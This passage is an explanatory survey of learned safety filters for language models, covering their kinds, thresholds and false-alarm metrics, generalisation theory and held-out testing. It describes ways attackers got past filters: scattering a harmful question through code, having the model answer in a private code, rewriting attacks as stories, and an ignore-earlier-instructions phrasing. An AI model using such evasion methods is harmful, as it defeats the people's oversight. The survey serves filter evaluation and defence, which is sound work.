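# Generalisation and complexity control in learned AI safety filters

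## What is a learned safety filter, and what does it mean for it to generalise?

A safety filter is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and flags the harmful ones. The operator can then block a flagged item or pass it to a person for review. Most current filters are used with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A filter can be a handwritten rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases. A learned filter instead gets its rule from data. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless text, label them, and adjust a model's parameters until its output matches the labels.

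Language models refuse many harmful requests because their developers train them to. Developers add a separate filter mainly because people write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get round that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had built to block information on chemical weapons. Adding the filters raised the refusal rate on a held-out set of jailbreak attempts from 14% to over 95%.

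A safety filter is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it keeps working on text outside its training data, because developers can't collect in advance all the text it will be used on. Standard remedies for classifiers that do well on their training data but worse elsewhere include penalties on complicated solutions, smaller models, pruning, and averaging several models. The classical arguments for these remedies assume that the new data is of the same kind as the training data. Safety filters also have to work on new kinds of data, and it isn't obvious that the same remedies help with that.

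### Where a filter sits

A filter can read the prompt, the response, or both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates prompt moderation, which judges whether a user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which judges whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. Stopping a request at the prompt uses less compute because the model never writes a response. But many prompts are ambiguous, and any harm shows only in the response.

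Anthropic's first system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the response. The response classifier produced a new score at every token, and the system cut the answer off once a score crossed a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways attackers got past this pair. One was to break a harmful question into fragments and scatter them through code, so that the prompt looked like ordinary programming. The other was to tell the model to write in a private code, with reagents renamed as food flavourings, so that the response looked harmless without the prompt. Anthropic then built a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. People hired to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier, which used about 50%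 more compute. Two is a small count, and the systems guarded different Claude models, so these figures give only a rough estimate of the improvement.

Filters also differ in how much text they judge at once. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes filters that judge single tokens, whole prompts or responses, and entire conversations. Only a filter that sees the entire conversation is likely to catch a request that someone spreads over ten messages.

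### Four kinds of filter

Of the filters that work from the text alone, small text encoders need the least computation. An encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole passage at once and outputs a label without generating text. Meta's PromptGuard 2 has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters and detects explicit jailbreak phrasing, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller version takes about 19 milliseconds per classification. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. It takes the label names as input along with the text, and in a single pass it returns labels for the safety of the prompt or response, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

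Guard models are language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to act as safety filters. They are much bigger; the ones that Zaratiana and colleagues use for comparison have 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training one can also take a lot of data. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, the guard model PolyGuard was fine-tuned on 1.91 million prompt-response pairs to cover 17 languages. Many guard models learn one fixed policy during training, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take the policy as part of their input and reason from it to a label.

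A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are trained parameters and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The guarded model produces its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes under a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model of 4 billion parameters. Their production system runs a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Only someone who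 can read the model's activations can use a probe.

Finally, a general language model can act as a filter with no further training if someone writes it an instruction. A recipe from Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of guidelines and a piece of text and tells it to return only ALLOW or BLOCK. Meta's AlignmentCheck works in a similar way, with a few examples in the prompt, and checks an AI agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. A filter of this kind has no training set of its own to overfit, but a developer can still overfit the instruction to a test set by repeatedly adjusting it. Labelled data still seems useful. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy.

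Developers also combine filters, often in a cascade: a cheap filter sees all traffic and passes only some of it to a costlier one.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most learned filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If $s(x)$ is the score of an item $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the filter flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$. Lowering $\tau$ catches more of the harmful items and sweeps up more of the harmless ones. The usual measures are:

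- Recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- False positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. It needs no threshold.

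Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall at an FPR of 0.1%. The filter catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095, or under 9%. If the FPR were 1% instead, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

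Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is close to useless in this setting. The filter in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a filter that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives no credit to a filter that never flags anything, but it depends heavily on the share of harmful items in the test set. The example filter has an F1 of 0.16. With the same recall and FPR, its F1 would be 0.97 on a test set that is half harmful. Safety benchmarks tend to resemble the half-harmful set. In the benchmark that Fomin (2026) assembled in *When Benchmarks Lie*, 47% of the items are malicious. Zaratiana and colleagues report their benchmark results as a version of F1, as is customary in the field, so readers can't work out from those results how many false alarms GLiGuard would raise on ordinary traffic.

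AUC does not depend on the mix. It does, however, average over every possible FPR, and most of those are rates that no operator would tolerate. The whole stretch below an FPR of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so a filter could catch nothing at all there and still have an AUC of 0.99. Meta's original PromptGuard came uncomfortably close to this. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared it with its successors on a private benchmark, made from datasets that were not in PromptGuard's training data:

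| Filter | AUC, English | Recall at 1% FPR, English | AUC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 0.98 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

PromptGuard 1 has a slightly higher English AUC than the 86-million-parameter version of PromptGuard 2. But at a false positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard 1 detects about a fifth of the attacks, while PromptGuard 2 detects nearly all of them.

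For deployment, a more useful measure is recall at a fixed, low false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmful items the filter catches when false alarms are held to a level the service can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a filter flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Nearly all of these conversations are harmless, so the flag rate is close to the FPR. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic get ten times the weight of misses, because real attacks are rare. False alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions get only a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic, because DeepMind can tolerate a few of them. Measuring recall at a low FPR requires a lot of data. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test set with 1,000 harmless items produces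 one false alarm on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### Splitting the error

A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. Its capacity, the range of functions it can represent, limits how much it can overfit. A filter with more capacity can draw a more intricate boundary between harmful and harmless content, but it can also fit that boundary to accidents in the training data.

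The "capacity" of a safety filter can mean either the number of parameters trained for the filter or the total number used to run it. A linear probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters has perhaps a few hundred thousand trained parameters, but it relies on the whole model to compute its input. It is therefore tiny by the first measure and larger than most guard models by the second. The claim that simpler filters generalise better could be true under one measure and false under the other.

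Regularisation is any change to training that favours some solutions over others in order to improve performance on unseen data. In its most common form it adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda R(f)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the output of the filter $f$ on training example $x_i$ is from its label $y_i$, $R(f)$ is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For Fomin's linear probes, $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. Sharma and colleagues use a penalty that makes their response classifier keep predicting the next token of the text, as an ordinary language model does, while it learns to detect harm. Zaratiana and colleagues add a term that discourages overconfident predictions.

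What are these measures supposed to reduce? Write $E_{\text{train}}$ for a filter's error rate on its training data, $E_{\text{same}}$ for its error rate on fresh data from the same sources, and $E_{\text{use}}$ for its error rate in use. Then

$$E_{\text{use}} = E_{\text{train}} + (E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{same}}).$$

The in-distribution gap is $E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{train}}$, and the shift gap is $E_{\text{use}} - E_{\text{same}}$. If a filter for requests about poisoning misses 2% of the harmful prompts in its training data, 5% of new ones from the same sources, and 30% in use, its in-distribution gap is 3 percentage points and its shift gap is 25.

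Each part could have its own cause. Training error remains if the filter only counts words, because it can't distinguish "I want to poison the rat, not the dog" from "I want to poison the dog, not the rat". An in-distribution gap opens if three harmful training prompts mention the village of Milton and the filter treats the name as a sign of harm, which helps with those three prompts and no others. A shift gap can arise if contractors wrote all the harmful prompts in tidy sentences, while the harmless ones came from hurried chat. Good punctuation then predicts harm equally well in the training data and in any new sample from the same two sources, so a conventional test doesn't reveal the problem. When the filter is in use, it misses a harmful request from a would-be poisoner who types in a hurry.

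A penalty that suppresses rare features would probably fix the Milton problem. It would leave the punctuation problem unchanged, or make it worse if punctuation is the simplest rule that fits the data. Whether such a penalty helps much therefore depends on which gap is larger, and for current filters it often seems to be the shift gap. Fomin's linear probe had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out data from its training sources and 0.912 on entirely new datasets. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 passes over their training data and saw no more than mild overfitting on their validation sets.

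The split is bookkeeping and has limits. A shift gap can be negative, as when the larger PromptGuard 2 scored better on translated text than on English. It can also come from two different faults: the filter may no longer rank harmful items above harmless ones, or the ranking may hold while all the scores move, so that the old threshold produces a new FPR. Cunningham and colleagues set both Anthropic's older pair of classifiers and its replacement to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the pair flagged 0.073% and the replacement 0.038%. Both rates fell, which means fewer false alarms, but a threshold set on one stream of harmless text evidently does not give the same FPR on another.

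### The shifts a filter meets

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it is used on. Some shifts are changes in the text. News events introduce new topics, and a filter that moves from a chat product to a coding product receives different harmless traffic. The language can also change. In the table above, the 22-million-parameter PromptGuard 2 falls from an AUC of 0.995 on English to 0.942 on the multilingual set. The format changes when text arrives as an email, the output of a software tool or a conversation of many turns instead of a single question. A change in length can harm performance more than any of these. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. Styles of attack also change as new jailbreaks circulate.

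A shift in policy changes the correct label for the same text. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 83.7 on the loose reading and 76.6 on the strict one. Compared with the loose reading, the strict reading scored 14 points lower on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another. The model was the same throughout, but the benchmarks use different definitions of harmful content. Such differences presumably explain some of what looks like poor generalisation in published comparisons.

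Base rates shift too. If the harmful exchanges in the earlier example rose from 100 in a million to 1,000, precision would climb from under 9% to about 49%, with recall and FPR unchanged. The guarded model also changes whenever its developer releases an update. A text filter then receives somewhat different responses. Updates affect a probe more, because its inputs are the activations of one particular model. The same activation values may no longer have the same meaning, so the developer has to check the probe again and probably retrain it.

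All of these can happen without anyone trying to beat the filter. Fomin distinguishes this passive kind of shift from an opponent who adapts, and the two require different calculations. Recall is an average over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse it. Against a filter with 95% recall, someone who tries 20 independent variants of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance can be higher, because attackers learn from each refusal, or lower, because operators can ban accounts after repeated flags.

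A fixed dataset can only partly imitate an attacker who adapts to the filter. For their "adaptive red teaming" test set, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once as part of a story. The probe they selected for further study missed 9% of the plain attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones, even though Gemini never saw the probe's verdicts. They also tried an iterative method with feedback and found it no better than the single rewrite. Cunningham and colleagues instead paid people to attack their final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. Those people made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. This result depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the filter, and it cannot be converted into a recall.

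## Does a simpler classifier generalise better in theory?

In classical learning theory, the answer is a qualified yes. If training picks a classifier from a small set of candidates, its in-distribution gap has a provable upper limit, which loosens as the set grows. Experiments with large neural networks have made this theory look much less useful in practice, and theorists still disagree about what should replace it.

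### The classical case for simplicity

Suppose a developer could collect a filter's training data many times over, from the same sources, and train a new copy each time. The copies would differ. If error means the squared distance between score and label, the expected error of a copy on an input $x$ splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2$$

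Here $\hat f(x)$ is the score from one copy, $y$ is the label, and $f^*(x)$ is the best possible prediction. The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average copy's score is from the best prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how much the copies' scores scatter around their average. The last, $\sigma^2$, is noise in the labels, for instance because reviewers disagree, and no filter can remove it.

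A filter that only counts words has high bias, since it confuses poisoning the rat with poisoning the dog whichever sample of prompts it is trained on. A filter that treats the village of Milton as a sign of harm has high variance, since another sample would probably not mention Milton. More capacity usually lowers bias and raises variance. Test error should then follow a U-shaped curve as capacity increases, and textbooks advise choosing the capacity where the error is lowest.

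The finite-class bound turns the worry about variance into a guarantee. Let $H$ be the set of all classifiers that training could produce and $|H|$ their number. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, and $\delta$ the risk of failure that the developer accepts. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ satisfies

$$E_{\text{same}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

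where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The square root is the limit on the in-distribution gap.

The proof starts with one classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages), the chance that this average falls more than $\varepsilon$ below the true error rate is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But training chooses a classifier after seeing the data, and it may choose one whose training error is low by luck. The chance that at least one of the $|H|$ candidates has a training error more than $\varepsilon$ below its true error rate is at most $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root in the bound, where the $\ln|H|$ term accounts for the number of candidates.

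Consider a linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ such probes, so $\ln|H| \approx 45{,}426$. With 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{(45{,}426 + 3)/200{,}000} \approx 0.48$, or 48 percentage points. If the probe makes 2% errors in training, the theorem guarantees an error rate of no more than 50%, which a coin could match on a balanced test set. The same sum for other filters, all with 100,000 examples:

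| What training chooses | Bits | Bound on the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (filter fixed in advance) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 16 of the 4,096 probe weights, the rest zero | about 404 | 3.8 |
| All 4,096 probe weights | 65,536 | 48 |
| 10 million added weights in a guard model | 160 million | about 2,350 |
| All weights of an 8-billion-parameter guard model | 128 billion | about 66,600 |

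An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the last two rows contain no information. A developer would need more than 44 billion examples to bring the bottom row below 100 points.

Only the weights that training on the filter's data can change count towards $H$, so the size of the model behind a probe doesn't affect the bound if that model was fixed beforehand. A loose bound doesn't mean that a filter will generalise badly. Fomin's linear probe was nearly perfect on held-out data from its training sources, but the theorem doesn't rule out a guard model that does as well or better. We can use parameter counts to identify which filters this kind of guarantee is available for, but not which filters overfit.

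Parameter counts can also understate capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite capacity in the formal sense if $\alpha$ has unlimited precision. The classical guarantee also depends on the set of candidate functions as a whole, not on how simple each function is, so a small set of very complicated functions gets the same bound as an equally small set of simple ones.

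### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the experiment that did most to upset this picture. They took CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Nothing then connects picture and label, so a network can only memorise. They trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 1.65 million parameters:

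| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Both rows used the same architecture, number of examples and training settings, but the gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. Any bound that depends only on $H$, $n$ and $\delta$ has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points and can't explain why the network did well on the true labels.

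Neither run used the usual regularisers. Adding random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, raised test accuracy on the true labels to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, where accuracy rose from 59.80% with no regularisers to 77.84% with all of them. Training on altered copies of the images, without the other regularisers, gave 72.95%, which is most of that gain. Regularisation helped, but the networks still generalised considerably without it.

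Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 100,000 activation vectors of length 4,096, that is 204,096 weights, which is small by current standards. A linear probe on the same vectors can typically fit random labels on only about two examples per weight, or about 8,000 in total. With 100,000 examples, the probe is therefore still the kind of classifier that classical theory was written for, unlike the guard model.

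### Double descent

If a network can fit anything, test error should be very high at the right end of the U-shaped curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) examined this region in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* by training classifiers on 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each classifier was a linear combination of $N$ fixed random functions of the pixels, and training adjusted only the $N$ coefficients. When many choices of coefficients fitted the data perfectly, they used the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients).

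For small $N$, the test error followed the U. It peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the classifier could first fit every training image exactly but had no predictive ability. As $N$ increased further, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. This second fall gives the pattern its name, double descent. Belkin and colleagues found the same shape with random forests, which average many decision trees, and with two-layer neural networks. For networks trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class.

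They argue that at the peak, essentially only one curve fits the data, and it has to bend through every noisy point. With more coefficients, many curves fit perfectly, and the procedure can choose a smoother one. In a toy version with 10 data points, the scaled norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 random functions to about 159 with 4,000.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in several kinds of modern network, over training time as well as model size. They proposed measuring capacity by the number of examples that a whole training procedure can fit almost perfectly, with test error peaking when this number is close to $n$. More data can therefore hurt, because it can bring $n$ closer to this capacity. The journal version, *Deep double descent*, reports that in some settings even four times as many examples made test performance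 worse. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), describing that work, notes that wrong labels make the peak higher. This could matter for filters, because people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

Large models probably don't often meet the double descent peak in practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, describes the pattern as appearing when training uses no early stopping or regularisation. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that developers normally use both, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent. A probe seems more likely to meet the peak. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights is right at the peak if it is fitted by least squares to about 4,096 examples with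 no penalty.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured how complex a trained network's predictions are on unseen examples, and found that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions there. The classic U-shaped curve of test error against model complexity may therefore be roughly right, and the mistake may have been to measure complexity by counting parameters.

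### Why training finds a good fit

When many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm often determines which one is chosen. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, reduces the error on a few examples at a time. In a linear model, each step adds multiples of those examples' inputs to the weight vector $w$, so if $w$ starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of training inputs. When the training inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. It has the smallest norm of any perfect fit, because any other perfect fit adds a component at right angles to every training input, which makes $w$ longer without changing any training score.

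With a single training example $x = (3, 4)$ and a target score of 5, gradient descent ends at $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, since $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. This vector has length 1, while $(5/3, 0)$ also fits but has length 1.67. The training objective doesn't penalise length, so the preference for the shorter vector is a by-product of the algorithm. This effect is usually called implicit regularisation.

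A small norm can't fully explain good generalisation, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly by this method and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. For deep networks, it is much less clear what training keeps small. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, calls finding the right measure "a challenging puzzle".

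For linear regression, at least, there is now an exact account of when a perfect fit to noisy labels does no damage. This is benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the minimum-norm fit and sorted the directions in which the inputs vary from the largest variance $\lambda_1$ downwards. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds this much to the expected squared error:

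$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of high-variance directions, and $R$ is the effective number of remaining, low-variance ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. The first fraction is the usual error from estimating $k$ quantities from $n$ examples. The second is small when the low-variance directions far outnumber the examples, because the noise is then spread across so many directions that it hardly affects any prediction. With 100,000 examples, 1,000 high-variance directions and 10 million low-variance ones of equal variance, each fraction is 0.01. If there were only as many low-variance directions as examples, the second fraction would be 1 and the noise would seriously harm the predictions. The total variance must also be small compared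 with $n$, or the fit distorts the real signal.

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 100,000 examples cannot benefit from benign overfitting, because it has far too few directions across which to spread the noise. A large guard model might benefit, but Bartlett and colleagues proved nothing about deep networks and called the extension to them an important open problem. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, with some other choices of norm, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data is Gaussian.

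### An older theory that may already cover this

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. His central idea is the soft preference, where a developer allows complicated functions but favours simple ones. His running example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. On three test problems, it did as well as or better than both plain 2nd-order and plain 15th-order polynomials at every training set size, because it became complicated only when fitting the data required it.

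The matching theorem is a small change to the finite-class bound. Before seeing the training data, give each classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1. For error rates, the bound becomes

$$E_{\text{same}}(h) \le E_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Giving every classifier equal weight recovers the counting bound. If shorter descriptions get more weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed classifier, so the bound depends on the compressed size, however many parameters the classifier has. Wilson cites a bound of this type which shows, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The counting bound on the same dataset would exceed 1,000 percentage points for a network with one million 16-bit parameters. Compression also explains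 the random-label experiment, because a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels has to store them and so can't be compressed to a small file.

Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He also doubts that gradient descent contributes much to generalisation. In experiments he cites, researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, and the resulting networks were competitive with those trained in the ordinary way. If he is right, most settings that fit the training data well also generalise well, and almost any search will find one.

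Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, a theorem links the simplicity of a set of candidate models to a small generalisation gap, whatever the problem. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of a single trained model, but a model with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that compression bounds can give meaningful numbers. But a compression bound is tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the weights assigned to models in advance, and this is an assumption about the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly treats the finding that neural networks tend to learn simple functions as a starting point for explaining why they generalise.

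Both sides can accept Wilson's theorem. It certifies a particular model once someone has trained and compressed it, but it doesn't guarantee in advance that a certifiable model exists. To guarantee a gap below 10 points with 100,000 examples, the compressed filter (or the compressed change to a pretrained model) would have to fit into about 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes. A developer rarely needs the theory for the in-distribution gap, because it is much easier to test the filter on fresh examples from the same sources. Testing on 10,000 of them gives an upper limit about 1.2 points above the measured error at 95% confidence.

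### When the distribution changes

Every result so far assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. The proof of the finite-class bound relies on this assumption to treat training error as an average centred on the true error rate. The experiments of Zhang, Belkin and their colleagues also fit it, since their test images came from the same collections as their training images. These results therefore apply only to the in-distribution gap.

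The two-feature example shows that a good tie-breaking rule can fail badly on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the first feature measures harmful content, the second measures tidy punctuation, and the two always occur in the ratio 3 to 4 in the training data. Gradient descent converges to $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, as before. When a harmful request arrives with careless punctuation, $x = (3, 0)$, its score falls from 5 to 1.8. The longer vector $(5/3, 0)$ would still give it 5. More data from the same sources wouldn't help, because both vectors score that data identically. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest features that fit, can cause the same kind of failure.

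Theory covers the new situation by adding a term for the distance between the two distributions. In a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$E_{\text{use}}(h) \le E_{\text{same}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the pair disagrees on data from the training sources and how often it disagrees on data in use. The other term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single classifier in $H$ achieves. It is large when the policy has changed, because no filter can be right about the same text under two conflicting policies.

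$H$ may contain one filter that responds to content and another that responds to punctuation. If these always agree on the training sources but disagree on 30% of items in use, $D$ is at least 0.30. $D$ does not depend on the number of training examples. Restricting $H$ can only lower $D$, because it leaves fewer pairs of filters that could disagree, but it can only raise $\lambda$, because it leaves fewer filters that might do well on both distributions. So the bound gives no general reason to expect a simpler filter to have a smaller shift gap.

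## Why do filters with near-perfect test scores fail on new data?

Most published tests of safety filters take their test prompts from the same sources as the training data. Such a test can reveal an in-distribution gap but not a shift gap. To estimate the shift gap, developers have to test on a kind of data they kept out of training, and the estimate depends heavily on which kind they choose.

### Four ways to hold back data

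Suppose a developer has ten datasets of prompts. Some contain only attacks, some contain only ordinary requests, and a few contain both.

The simplest test is a random split. The developer pools all the prompts, shuffles them, trains on four fifths and scores the remaining fifth. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this with a different fifth each time, so that every prompt is scored by a classifier that didn't train on it. Many datasets also come with an official test set, which works much like a random split because it comes from the same source. A random split exposes memorised accidents such as the village of Milton, but not a reliance on tidy punctuation. If the data contains near-copies, it may not measure the in-distribution gap properly either. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that the prompts in one attack family of a public collection all shared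 the same underlying request, and built a replacement with 850 different requests.

Alternatively, the developer can remove one category of attack from the training data and test on that category to see how the filter handles a new kind of attack. But if the remaining attacks come from the same datasets as the removed ones, the filter can still raise its score by recognising the source. Fomin points to this weakness in TaskTracker, an earlier probe whose developers held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets. The developer can avoid this problem by removing every dataset that belongs to the category.

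Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes one whole dataset at a time. With ten datasets, the developer trains ten classifiers, each on nine datasets, and tests each on the tenth. This exposes reliance on anything peculiar to one source, such as its format or its authors' style. But everything changes at once, sometimes including the definition of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing safety datasets cover only fragments of the range of risks and sort them into inconsistent categories. A filter can therefore fail on the tenth dataset simply because it applies the definitions of harm it learned from the other nine. LODO can also be too lenient, because if two datasets were built by the same method, one stays in the training data while the other serves as the test.

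Finally, someone can write new prompts and keep them private. Of these tests, only this one suits a guard model with undisclosed training data, because an outsider can't retrain the model with a given dataset left out and doesn't know which public prompts it has already trained on. But new prompts may also be harder than old ones or reflect their writer's habits, and a low score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

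All four tests use fixed prompts, and an attacker who adapts to a particular filter can do worse damage than any of them reveals.

### What leaving out a dataset does to the score

Fomin compared most of these protocols on the same benchmark of 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools, and harmless text from several collections. One dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it into a similar one, which left 17 for LODO. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

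The main filter was a linear probe on the final-layer activation vector of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. In five-fold cross-validation its AUC was 0.996, on the official test sets it was 0.997, and under LODO it was 0.912. In other words, a random harmless prompt outscored a random harmful one about 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time under LODO, or 22 times as often. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models:

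| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models' cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, so a developer can't use them to choose between the models. Under LODO, the scores differ by up to 0.091. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B gave a LODO AUC of 0.910, almost the same as for the 8-billion-parameter version.

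The averages conceal large differences between datasets. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy with and without the source in the training data (the two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little):

| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
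| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
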